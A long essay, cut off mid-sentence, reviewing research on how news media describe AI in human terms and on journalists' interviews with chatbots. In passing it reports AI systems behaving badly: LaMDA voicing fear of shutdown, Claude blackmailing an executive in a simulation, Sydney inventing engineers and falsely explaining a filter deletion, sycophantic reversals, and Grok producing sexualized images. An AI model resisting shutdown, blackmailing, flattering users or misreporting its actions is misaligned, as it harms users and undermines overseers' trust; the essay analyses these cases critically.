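For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. In these articles, 49,120 sentences mention AI. A program identified the kind of situation each sentence describes and the role each participant plays in it, such as the speaker of a statement or the holder of an opinion. It labelled AI as a speaker, thinker, perceiver or something similar in 1,201 sentences, or 2.4 percent, and people then judged these candidates.

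Two coders sorted 390 of those sentences into four groups: not human-like, established technical terms such as "machine learning", human-like descriptions of what a system does, and strongly human-like descriptions that imply thoughts or feelings. They agreed on only 65 percent of the sentences from before the launch and 59.5 percent of those from after it. The coder with a computer science background tended to label sentences as technical terms or not human-like, while the coder from the social sciences more often labeled them as human-like.

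The computer scientist may be the better judge of what reporters meant, since many of these phrases started as technical shorthand. But the critics object to what readers take from the words, and most readers are not computer scientists. Neither coder can stand in for a reader, because a coder looking for human-like wording notices phrases that a casual reader passes over.

Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. Nguyen and Wischnewski measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Their coders reached 0.76 on whether a sentence made the model an agent, and 0.78 on whether it used mental wording, where they had the dictionary to guide them. Shardlow and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement because they regard the judgment as subjective and wanted the final labels to reflect several people's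 readings. That choice is defensible, but it means readers can't tell how much the result would have changed with three different students.

The results also depend on whether researchers code whole articles or individual sentences. In Singapore, researchers hand-coded 336 articles from three major news websites, asking among other things whether each portrayed conversational AI as a tool or as a social actor, meaning something people deal with as they would with a person. The articles mostly portrayed it as a tool, and they tended to stress benefits and advances. This doesn't contradict Shardlow's 88 percent, because an article can explain over 800 words that a bank's chatbot is a tool for cutting queues and mention once that the chatbot "understands" Singlish. A coder judging the whole article would say it portrays a tool, even though a coder judging each sentence would record a human-like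 claim.

### Guessing the missing pronoun

AnthroScore, a program by Cheng and colleagues, rates how human a sentence makes its subject sound. It relies on English having separate pronouns for people and things, rather than on a list of verbs or a human reader. Most English speakers would fill the blank in "____ burst into tears" with "he" or "she", and the blank in "____ runs on four batteries" with "it".

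The program finds each sentence that mentions the system in question and blanks out the mention. It passes the sentence to RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, which gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of belonging in the gap. The program adds up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her" to get P(human), and those of "it" and "its" to get P(non-human). The score of the sentence s is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

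A(s) = ln [ P(human) / P(non-human) ]

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. A score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a nonhuman one, and −1 means the reverse. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

In an example with invented probabilities, RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a total of 0.08 and the non-human pronouns a total of 0.32 for the sentence "AI needs data to make good predictions". The remaining 0.60 goes to words such as "everyone" and "science", which the program ignores. The score is ln(0.08/0.32) = −1.39, which means "it" and "its" are four times as likely as "he" and "she". For "AI needs a friend", the totals are 0.60 and 0.05, so the score is ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. An article containing just these two sentences would average 0.55, which is mildly human-like, although the first sentence scores as non-human and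 the second as strongly human-like.

Whether −1.39, the invented score for "AI needs data", counts as human-like depends on the cut-off. When Cheng and colleagues drew 300 sentences at random from their collection, the average score was −3.28, which makes a non-human pronoun about 27 times as likely as a human one. They checked the program against human judgment and found that sentences people labelled human-like scored above average more often than others. If the average is the cut-off, −1.39 is on the human-like side. But it is well below the cut-off of 1 that the same researchers used to study which verbs go with human-like sentences.

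Two of the researchers labelled the sentences used to check the program against human judgment. On the random set, their agreement was at first only moderate, at 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements and labelling again, they reached 0.87. One of their rules was not to count a model learning patterns from data as human-like, since that is what such models are for. Yet "learn" is among the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences in their research papers, so the program's scores conflict with the researchers' own rule on one of the most common verbs in the field.

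Shardlow and colleagues ran AnthroScore on 119 research abstracts that their coders had labelled. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the coders' labels, where 1 is a perfect match, while a model the researchers had trained on other abstracts from the same collection reached 0.52. The comparison put AnthroScore at a disadvantage because it had not been adapted to those coders' labels. The researchers also set it to search only for language models, by name or in phrases such as "language model", so it would have missed sentences about "our system". Even so, a correlation of 0.19 means that the two methods measure rather different things.

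| Sentence | Verb search | Coder reading in context | AnthroScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI needs data" | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Depends on the cut-off |
| "The chatbot apologized" | Missed: wrong name, and not a mental verb | Counts, as human-like communication | Probably high |
| "Large language models don't actually think" | Missed if the search covers only "AI" and "ChatGPT" | A denial of human-likeness | High |
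| A sentence crediting DeepMind with making AI models that can mimic human cognition | Missed: no mental verb | May count, as a comparison with people | Low |

The last two rows use sentences that Cheng and colleagues list as examples of high and low scores. The denial scores high because of its wording. The sentence about mimicking human cognition scores low because it describes DeepMind making the models, and things people make are seldom called "him" or "her". AnthroScore measures how a sentence treats the system grammatically and by association, not what the sentence claims about the system, which a careful reader would mostly go by.

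AnthroScore can also detect hints of personality that a list of verbs would miss. Verwilghen (2025), in *When Algorithms 'Think'*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tried a dependency parser on 50,900 news sentences and AnthroScore on 1,000. The parser caught active wording, in which the AI does something, and AnthroScore picked up subtler and more metaphorical cases.

In Nguyen and Wischnewski's collection of articles about language models, 45.5 percent use wording that makes a model the doer of an action, but only 8.8 percent use wording that says a model thinks or knows. They found no wording that gave a model feelings. Together, the methods make it reasonably clear that critics are right that journalists often describe chatbots as doing things, but overstate how often reporters describe them as having thoughts or feelings.

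### Outlets, periods and products

In Nguyen and Wischnewski's collection, mental wording appeared more often than expected in *The New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP. Its frequency did not differ detectably between regions, although European and North American outlets gave more space to risks and ethics, and Asian outlets gave more to education, business and practical uses. This suggests that house style and the kind of article an outlet favors matter more than national attitudes to machines.

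It also complicates comparisons between studies. *The New York Times* is one of the three sources in Shardlow's sample of 49 articles, which may partly explain why the sample's descriptions of chatbots look so human-like. Ryazanov and colleagues left the newspaper out because they used only free sites. They reasoned that free sites reach more people, while earlier researchers had relied heavily on papers read by the well-informed.

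They found that the share of sentences in which AI is given a human role fell from 3.22 percent in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 2.33 percent in the six months after. This was surprising, because the arrival of a program that talks should have increased human-like wording.

Much of the fall seems to have come from the decline of one cliché. In the summer of 2022, new image generators inspired a run of stories about celebrities' future faces, with lines like "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". Such sentences made up more than a fifth of the human-like sentences from before the launch, and between 5 and 9 percent of those the coders read from after it. Without them, a rough calculation from the coders' figures puts the share of human-like sentences at about 2.5 percent before the launch and 2.2 percent after, a difference small enough to be chance.

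The researchers counted only sentences in which "AI" or "the AI" was the speaker or thinker, so "ChatGPT said" did not qualify. When they looked at "ChatGPT" separately, they found that it mostly appeared in situations of communication, answering questions or receiving requests, whereas "AI" appeared as a tool, a research topic or a maker of things. Reporters who would have written "AI said" may have switched to the product's name. The fall from 3.22 to 2.33 percent is therefore good evidence about the word "AI" but weak evidence about chatbots.

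Among the sentences that did count, the kind of human-likeness changed, from image generators that "thought" to chatbots that "said" things. Both coders found that descriptions of what a system does grew most, largely because of phrases like "we asked AI". Such wording is hard to avoid because a chatbot produces sentences, and "said" is the usual verb for reporting them.

ChatGPT also dominated news about language models in these years, appearing in 82.5 percent of the articles on the subject that Nguyen and Wischnewski studied. Google's Bard or Gemini appeared in 15.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude in 2.5 percent. These figures can't show whether reporters describe Claude more personally than ChatGPT, which would be worth knowing because the companies give their chatbots different characters.

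### Headlines

Headlines may well describe chatbots in more human terms than the articles beneath them, because headline writers have little space and "ChatGPT admits" is shorter than an accurate description. The available evidence is related to this question but doesn't quite answer it.

Cheng and colleagues collected 13,719 headlines, each with the opening lines of its story, from news items that cited research papers in computer science and statistics. On average, the headlines scored higher than the abstracts of research papers on AnthroScore, a measure of human-like wording. This held in each of the ten largest research fields, and also when they compared the headlines only with the papers those stories cited. Human-like wording rose in the abstracts between 2007 and 2023, but they found no significant rise in the headlines. Headlines about language models did not score clearly higher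 than other headlines, although research papers about language models did score higher than other papers.

These comparisons set headlines against scientists' summaries, which are drier than most newspaper writing. They also cover only stories that cite a paper, which leaves out lawsuits, product launches and interviews with chatbots. Shardlow and colleagues used the full text of articles and found a smaller gap. In their study, 24.5 percent of claims in news articles were human-like, against 22.7 percent in research abstracts. The news wording was stronger, with 7.3 percent of claims explicitly human-like, against 2.9 percent in the abstracts. To find out whether headlines add human-likeness that the articles lack, researchers would have to score both parts of the same articles.

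González-Arias and López-García instead built an index from the headlines of ten newspapers to measure alarm and the autonomy that headlines give to AI. Alarm and human-like wording are easy to confuse because some notorious headlines have both. But "AI could destroy millions of jobs" is alarming and has no mental verb, while "ChatGPT loves a limerick" isn't alarming, even though "loves" is a mental verb.

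Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, the share of sentences describing AI in human-like terms fell while danger became more prominent. The share of articles that mentioned danger, crime, weapons or the like rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the share of the text taken up by warnings roughly tripled. Two coders also read 400 of the sentences about danger. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of them before the launch and 64 percent after, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Some of the increase concerned specific abuses such as fraud, but references to threats from AI that didn't explain the threat also roughly doubled.

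Over these twelve months, therefore, a rise in either alarm or human-like wording did not indicate a rise in the other. Either could make a reader fear AI, so experimenters have to vary them separately.

### What an average leaves out

Reporters use human-like wording for different purposes, and counting phrases doesn't distinguish between them. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that some articles uncritically repeated companies' descriptions of their products, and some used words about the mind as routine shorthand. Others used human-like words to criticize chatbots, for instance by calling them "bullshitters". Only about 6 percent of the sentences with a language model as the subject denied that it had agency.

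Counts also give every article the same weight, however many people read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 articles describe AI without human-like language and have 10,000 readers each, while one article about a chatbot's secret desires has five million. That one article is 1 percent of the coverage but 83 percent of the reading. Researchers would need traffic figures to do this calculation for real articles, and publishers rarely share them.

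The amount of coverage matters as well as its make-up. Ryazanov and colleagues collected an average of 132 articles per month from before ChatGPT's launch and 842 per month from after it. The share of sentences describing AI in human-like terms fell, but the number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. People who read only about AI became slightly less likely to come across such a sentence in any given article, but those who read whatever was on the front page became far more likely to see one because AI appeared there more often.

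Where a description appears also matters. Subscribers who never opened the *Journal*'s article could still read the notification about it, and the picture on *Der Spiegel*'s cover about the OpenAI agents would not be included in a count of verbs. Both appeared too late for most of this research, as Shardlow's articles are from 2023 and Nguyen and Wischnewski's run to 2024. Reporters then were mostly writing about programs that answered questions. The stories about agents that "went rogue" date from 2026, so the rates from 2022 to 2024 may be a poor guide to them.

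A few famous stories could matter more than all the rest if people remember striking cases and forget routine ones. They could also matter less if readers treat sensational headlines as entertainment. Researchers can't tell which is true just by counting stories.

The counts are least reliable for the most human-like coverage, the long conversations with chatbots that newspapers print. Most of the human-like language in these comes from the chatbot, speaking in the first person. Ryazanov and colleagues examined only sentences that mention AI by name, and the Iowa researchers searched for "AI" and "ChatGPT". Neither method would count a printed reply such as "I want to be free".

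## What happens when a journalist interviews a chatbot?

In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine produced the reply "I want to be free" in an interview with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*. Since then, a magazine has given a chatbot a questionnaire, a talk show has run a panel of three chatbots, and a US senator has questioned one on video. The value of these replies as evidence depends on how the interviewers got them.

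### LaMDA and Sydney

An engineer, not a journalist, conducted the first chatbot interview to cause a stir. In March 2022, Blake Lemoine and a colleague at Google questioned LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) presents the exchange as an interview in which LaMDA argued for its own personhood "in its own words and on its own terms". Near the start, Lemoine typed that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The reply was "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Later he asked what it was afraid of, and the reply described "a very deep fear of being turned off". When he asked if that would be something like death, the reply was that it would be "exactly like death".

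Lemoine wrote the document for colleagues, but it reached *The Washington Post*. Google put him on leave and later fired him. In the same interview, LaMDA's replies also describe enjoying time with friends and family, meditating daily, and going days without talking to anyone. Anyone who accepts the reply about fearing shutdown as testimony has to explain why the replies about friends and family should be treated differently.

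Roose (2023) admitted in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone" during a conversation of about two hours and some 10,000 words. According to the transcript, he first asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, and the reply was no. He then brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that they hide and repress. The chatbot's reply was doubtful and included the line "I'm just a chat mode." Roose typed that he could imagine such a self wanting to change its rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible".

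The chatbot produced the famous lines about wanting to be free, powerful and alive only after that. It prefaced them with two caveats, "Please remember that this is not the real me" and "If I have a shadow self". Roose's column kept the "if", but the *Times* headlined the transcript "I Want to Be Alive", with a devil emoji.

In the second hour the chatbot said its name was Sydney, told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He had not asked for any of this and tried several times to change the subject, so leading questions don't explain everything it said.

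### An apology that nobody at xAI wrote

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and girls into sexualized images. A user then told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok's reply expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter.

Reuters reported Grok's output as a response to the scandal over its sexual images, under a headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". *Newsweek*'s headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". The other outlets seem to have adapted the Reuters story, according to James Ball's *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026). xAI, the company behind Grok, had issued no such statement. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it replied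 only "Legacy Media Lies", according to Molloy's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026).

Another user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" and got one that told offended people to log off. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* printed both. It also reported that Grok was still producing such images days after the press said a fix was under way. *Wired* counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress that Grok produced in under five minutes, and Reuters changed its headline.

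Reporters had some reason to mistake Grok's January apology for a statement from xAI. In July 2025, xAI had used Grok's account to apologize for the chatbot's antisemitic posts, and TechCrunch's report, *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), judged that apology to be the company's official statement. The January apology came from the same account, also in the first person, and only the user's request above it showed the difference. The technology journalist Casey Newton, quoted in User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability*, had some sympathy for reporters who asked the company for comment, got an insult and were left with Grok's text. But they could have printed the insult as the company's response.

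### Dawkins, a questionnaire and a panel

In May 2026 the website UnHerd published *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay by the biologist Richard Dawkins about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot (Dawkins, 2026). After a day of talking to it, Dawkins asked, "Claude, what is it like to be Claude?" The question alludes to a paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Claude gave a long, hedged reply that began "I genuinely don't know with any certainty what my inner life is" and described the conversation as "genuinely engaging".

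Dawkins's own view was less cautious than the reply. He gave Claude a novel he was writing, and its response moved him to tell it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia, as Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*. The subtitle of his essay in UnHerd was "Could this AI be conscious?", but the essay also had a longer title that included "Claude appears to be conscious", which Haggstrom quotes in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*.

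On 11 November 2026 the British magazine *Prospect* printed a questionnaire with Claude. The magazine asked the chatbot for its favourite book of this century (Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* trilogy), whether it followed any sports (cricket, "after a fashion") and whether it was conscious. Claude's answer to the last question began "I don't know". According to the headline, the chatbot "reveals" its view on censorship "and whether it's conscious".

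Zev Shalev, who hosts a show called Narativ, put Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on a live panel on 14 September. In *THREE AIs ADMIT ON AIR THEY PROTECT THEIR MAKERS*, Shalev (2026) writes that he asked Claude whether it protected its own interests. Its reply began "Yes, sometimes" and added that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that listeners were entitled to ask whether its hedging was loyalty. ChatGPT replied "That was a dodge in effect" after Shalev called one of its answers corporate. Gemini replied that guardrails shaped by Google pulled it towards caution. Anyone can assume that a company trains its product with the company's interests in mind, so "admit" wrongly suggests that these were secrets. The interesting question is whether the products actually favor their makers, and how much, which Shalev could not find out by asking them.

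### A senator tries it

Politicians have interviewed chatbots too. According to IBTimes UK, Senator Bernie Sanders released a nine-minute video on 19 March 2026 in which he asked Claude how companies use personal data. The video's caption, reproduced in Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), described what the AI said as "shocking".

Sanders also asked whether there should be a moratorium on new data centers. Claude's reply described the tradeoffs and favored targeted rules on data. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules. The next reply began "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive" and backed the moratorium.

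Claude changed its position when Bernie Sanders pushed back during a video interview. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders "Interviewed" A Chatbot To Expose AI's Secrets* (2026), attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. In his own interview, he told Claude that he wanted to show how silly the video was, and its replies criticized the video. But Sanders had offered a reason, and a sensible adviser might change position on hearing it. To tell whether Claude was responding to the reason or just agreeing with its user, someone would have to start from the same answer, push just as hard in the opposite direction, and see whether Claude changes its position again.

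In *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought Claude was "actually pretty good on the issues". A sycophantic answer could also be good, since a sycophantic chatbot agrees with users even when they are right. But if Claude was only agreeing with Sanders, its answer would add nothing to what he already believed, except the impression that someone else shared his view.

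### From training to transcript

The maker's training and hidden instructions give a chatbot its character before an interview begins. LaMDA opened by introducing itself as "knowledgeable, friendly and always helpful". Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the Bing chatbot, and it had leaked before Roose's interview. His column describes the chatbot telling him a secret, that its real name was Sydney, but the transcript shows that he had already typed the name himself in his third question, "is it Sydney?"

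The interviewer's questions shape the chatbot's answers. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a question about dark desires usually gets an answer about dark desires. Even the questioner's name can matter. Gizmodo's *Hey Bernie, That's Not an AI Agent* describes a test by Will Manidis, who asked Claude about data collection while claiming to be Bernie Sanders and then while claiming to be Donald Trump. Claude described collection on a huge scale to "Sanders" and told "Trump" that it was mostly harmless.

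A chatbot produces each reply by processing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so something it made up an hour ago counts as much as something true. When Roose asked Sydney for the names of the engineers who had built it, it gave him Alice, Bob and Carol, who, as far as anyone can tell, never existed. At his request, it added surnames and funny stories, including one about a birthday cake made with salt. When Roose pointed out that he couldn't find these people on the companies' websites, the chatbot explained that they used false names with it. He said this was unfair and asked how it felt, and it replied that it felt as if the engineers were using it, lying to it and hurting it.

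Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a company post from the same month, gives a similar account. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip out of its intended tone, partly because it tended to reflect the tone of the questions. That tendency also weakens Narativ's headline about three AIs. The chatbots on the panel shared one transcript, so the second to "confess" already had the first confession in its input. Three separate conversations would have been better evidence.

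Chatbots usually generate each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Lemoine noticed that LaMDA's personality varied from one conversation to another.

### How selection makes rare replies look typical

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot voices fear of being shut down in 5 percent of runs. A reporter who tries once will probably get nothing worth printing. The chance of getting no such reply in 20 independent runs is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36, so the chance of seeing the fear at least once is

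1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Leading questions make this much quicker. If they raise the rate from 5 to 30 percent, three tries give a 66 percent chance.

Choosing which reply to print also removes most of the information the reply would give about the chatbot. Imagine a second chatbot that voices the fear in half of its runs. If a reporter commits in advance to one run and prints whatever happens, the fear is ten times as likely to appear with the second chatbot as with the first, so the result helps to tell them apart. If the reporter tries 20 times and prints the fear if it ever appears, it is almost certain to appear with the second chatbot and 64 percent likely with the first, a ratio of only about 1.6. A reader who sees the printed reply and doesn't know about the other runs learns very little about which kind of chatbot produced it.

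This kind of selection can happen even if no reporter tries more than once, because 20 reporters can each interview a chatbot and only the one who gets a story publishes it. Roose told Thompson (2023), in *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild*, that he started testing the chatbot's limits after seeing screenshots of other people's strange conversations. The journalist John Battelle was unusually open about selection. In *First Person Singularities, Epistemic Supply Chains, and Load Bearing Euphemisms*, Battelle (2026) explains that he decided to interview Claude and publish the result only if it was interesting. He told Claude this in his first message, so the condition became part of the text that shaped the replies.

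### Editing and the headline

Lemoine's "interview" combined nine conversations, four of his own and five of his colleague's, held on two different days. In his note on method, he wrote that they cut the material for length and sometimes reordered exchanges. They also edited some of their own questions and marked those edits. They left LaMDA's words unchanged, except that they joined up its replies when they had told it to continue. Editing a question can change the meaning of the reply even when the reply itself is unedited. The raw conversations were available to colleagues. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* made the editing its headline.

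The *Times* took more care and printed Roose's whole conversation, removing only some annotations with links. In *Prospect*'s questionnaire, Claude's second answer refers to something that "the next answer explains". A chatbot answering one question at a time could not know what it would write next, so either Claude had all the questions at once or somebody revised the text.

Headlines are short and tend to drop qualifications. They left out Sydney's "if", presented Claude's "I don't know" as something it "reveals", and described as an apology a text that a stranger had told Grok to write.

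### Can a model report on itself?

None of this proves that a chatbot's statements about itself are always empty, and researchers have begun to test them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for calling such a statement introspection:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state that it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different statement.
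- That dependence must run inside the model, and not through the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model must have represented the state as a state of its own, and not merely expressed it, as a person can shout without noticing that they are angry.

A model's statement that it is a "transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it fails the second condition if the model is only repeating what its maker trained it to write.

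Researchers can test the second condition by changing a model's internal state directly. In a method called concept injection, they record the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and add it to the model's activity while it handles an unrelated request. Then they ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in some trials the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in a text it locates one.

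One group of researchers trained a model to predict its own behavior, and it did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behavior, which suggests some inside knowledge. Other results are discouraging. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models' advantage in describing their own judgments of language came largely from similar models behaving alike. When researchers planted hints to the right answer in a question, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

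*Don't Ask* (2026) is the study most relevant to interviews. Researchers asked models to rate their own emotional states with a number. The ratings changed when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward an emotion, so they had some connection to what was happening inside it. But a rating often matched the internal signal for a different emotion better than the signal for the emotion the model was asked about, and asking for a rating disturbed the state it was supposed to measure. *Don't Ask* recommends against using a self-report as a measurement until someone has shown that it tracks the model's state as it was before the question.

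In these experiments, researchers can check a model's report against its internal activity, and in concept injection they know the right answer because they inserted the concept themselves. An interviewer has only the model's reply, and how much that matters depends on what the interviewer asks.

### Feelings, employers and mistakes

When a journalist asks a chatbot about its inner life, the reply is mostly evidence of its training and of the conversation. LaMDA's replies claimed personhood, Claude's express uncertainty, and ChatGPT's reply to Dawkins, which Ingram quotes in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*, described it as made of "code and circuits, not neurons". Within days of Roose's column, Microsoft changed Bing so that it would no longer discuss its "feelings", and a company can presumably also train a chatbot to make such statements.

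The same reasoning applies to denials. A commenter on Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026), a blog post about the essay, suggested giving some weight to ChatGPT's "admission" that it isn't conscious. But if OpenAI trained it to write that, the denial is no better evidence than LaMDA's claim to be a person. AI companies rely on such statements too, as the main evidence in the assessments they now publish of their models' welfare, according to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026).

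People expect employees to know things about their employer, and some expect chatbots to know about the companies that made them. In early 2026, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage, who were accusing Google of training Gemini on copyrighted books, cited in their complaint a statement by Gemini that its training data included the text of N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. James Ball objects that a trained model has no access to the texts it learned from, so it can't look the book up. Jay Edelson, whose law firm brought the case, answered that the complaint rested on Gemini's reproducing long passages word for word. That is much stronger evidence, because people can compare the output with the book.

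A chatbot connected to the web can report on its maker, but its source is then the web page. When Battelle asked Claude to confirm that its search results came from the company Brave, Claude searched the web and found that Anthropic had listed Brave Search among its suppliers, which any reporter could check. When he asked how often users' questions led to a search, Claude found no figure and suggested asking Anthropic.

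Narativ's question about bias towards the maker is more interesting, because researchers have found that models can sometimes describe tendencies they picked up in training without being told about them. So "I lean towards Anthropic" might be true and might even come from the model's own workings. Shalev could have tested the claim by describing the same misconduct to Claude many times, attributing it to Anthropic half the time and to Google the other half, and comparing the verdicts.

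When a journalist asks a chatbot to explain its own mistake, the reliability of the answer depends on whether the chatbot has any record of what happened. If the mistake is in the current conversation, the chatbot can process that text again and may identify the error correctly. Grok produced an apology that attributed an image from another conversation to "a failure in safeguards," but the chatbot had no means of investigating what had gone wrong.

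Even within one conversation, a chatbot can give a false reason for something it or other software did. Sydney's answers twice vanished from Roose's screen when they became too extreme, and Roose thought Microsoft's safety filter had deleted them. After the second time, he asked the chatbot why it had stopped, and it replied, "I stopped answering because I felt uncomfortable." Later another answer disappeared, and he asked which line had triggered the filter. This time it replied that it didn't know, which would have made a weaker headline but was probably accurate.

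### Publicity or news?

Critics of chatbot interviews call them promotion. Desert Sage's *Stop interviewing chatbots* describes them as "tech PR, not journalism" and urges reporters to cover chatbots as products and question the developers, employers and workers they affect. Tafani, in *when you talk about these systems as conscious*, quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as saying that people who describe AI systems as conscious are "doing marketing for these companies". In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society cites the *Times*'s "be alive" story as an example of treating a tool as if it had thoughts. In the same article, the technology reporter Paris Martineau proposes that newsrooms ban the practice.

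Roose's column is a poor example of publicity, though. A week earlier he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favorite search engine, but in the column he withdrew that and called the chatbot unready for human contact. His conversation showed that a product from one of the world's largest companies could spend an hour trying to break up a user's marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and a later note from the company gives the limit as six turns.

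Printing the transcript also let readers check the story, and without it no one could see the missing "if" or the made-up engineers. That defence has limits, since far more people see a headline than read 10,000 words. It takes experiments to find out whether a chatbot's own words change what those readers believe.

The defence is much weaker for *Prospect* and Narativ. A chatbot's taste in novels is entertainment, not news about the product, though it's hard to see how it harms readers. Narativ's panel discussed serious subjects, including whether AI companies should regulate themselves. The three chatbots had no live search and argued from what Shalev told them, so the audience spent an hour hearing his information reworded. He could have asked people who had information of their own.

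Gizmodo also defended the Sanders video, arguing that if Anthropic's chief executive ever testifies before Congress, he may have to explain why the company's own product described data collection as it did. He could easily answer that Claude's replies vary with the questioner, but a company ought to have to explain that too. Manidis's two prompts, one as Sanders and one as Trump, are more useful evidence about Claude than the nine-minute video, although he would need to repeat each many times to rule out chance.

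## Does human-like wording change what readers think of AI?

In the most thorough framing experiment on AI wording so far, people's opinions about AI changed by nearly the same amount whether they read human-like or machine-like wording. Other experiments have found effects, but mostly on narrower questions, and the texts they compared often differed in more than wording.

### Eight pages in two wordings

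Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans with no computer science background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read seven to eight pages of excerpts from three published pieces. Some read about large language models in an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its model o1-preview. Others read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

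The researchers prepared each packet in a human-like and a machine-like wording. For the machine-like version, they replaced verbs that people associate with humans and changed who performs the action, so that "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". In the packet about language models, the thing nobody fully understands changes from "how they think and make the decisions they do" to "the mechanisms behind them". The facts stay nearly the same, except that the machine-like packet about recommendation systems mentions the companies that use them to influence people, while the human-like one describes the systems themselves as influencing people.

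A fifth group read about the dangers of AI in a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers did not edit the language of these pieces.

Everyone answered a survey before reading and another afterwards. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. Of these, 366 had read a human-like packet, 352 a machine-like one and 97 the packet about dangers.

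The surveys measured thirteen outcomes. For three of them, participants read short stories in which someone's use of AI leads to harm, then ranked the user, the company behind the system and the AI from most to least responsible. Three others covered whether humans may lose control of AI, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Six were about whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and the last was the average of those six.

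### Why the researchers compared changes

People who read about language models rated AI's effect on society 0.13 higher afterward, whether the text used human-like or machine-like wording. The human-like group went from 2.20 to 2.33, and the machine-like group went from 1.84 to 1.97. (The question had five answers, and a higher score is more favorable to AI.) The 0.36 gap between the groups after reading doesn't show an effect of wording, because the gap was the same size before they read anything.

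Hou and colleagues therefore measured the effect of wording as a difference between two changes:

δ = (after − before, human-like group) − (after − before, machine-like group)

Here that gives 0.13 − 0.13 = 0. The researchers calculated δ for each technology and averaged the two to get a pooled effect. The table shows the average change in each group on three of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Language models, human-like | Language models, machine-like | Recommendations, human-like | Recommendations, machine-like | Dangers of AI |
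|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

Human-like wording had a pooled effect of about 0.03 points on each of the three outcomes. On the loss of control outcome, for example, the average change was −0.52 in the two groups given human-like wording and −0.55 in the two given machine-like wording.

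### How strong is the evidence for "no effect"?

A difference of 0.03 could mean that wording does nothing, or that the study was too small or too noisy to show what it does. The usual significance test can't separate these, because it can only count against the idea of no effect and never in its favor. So Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

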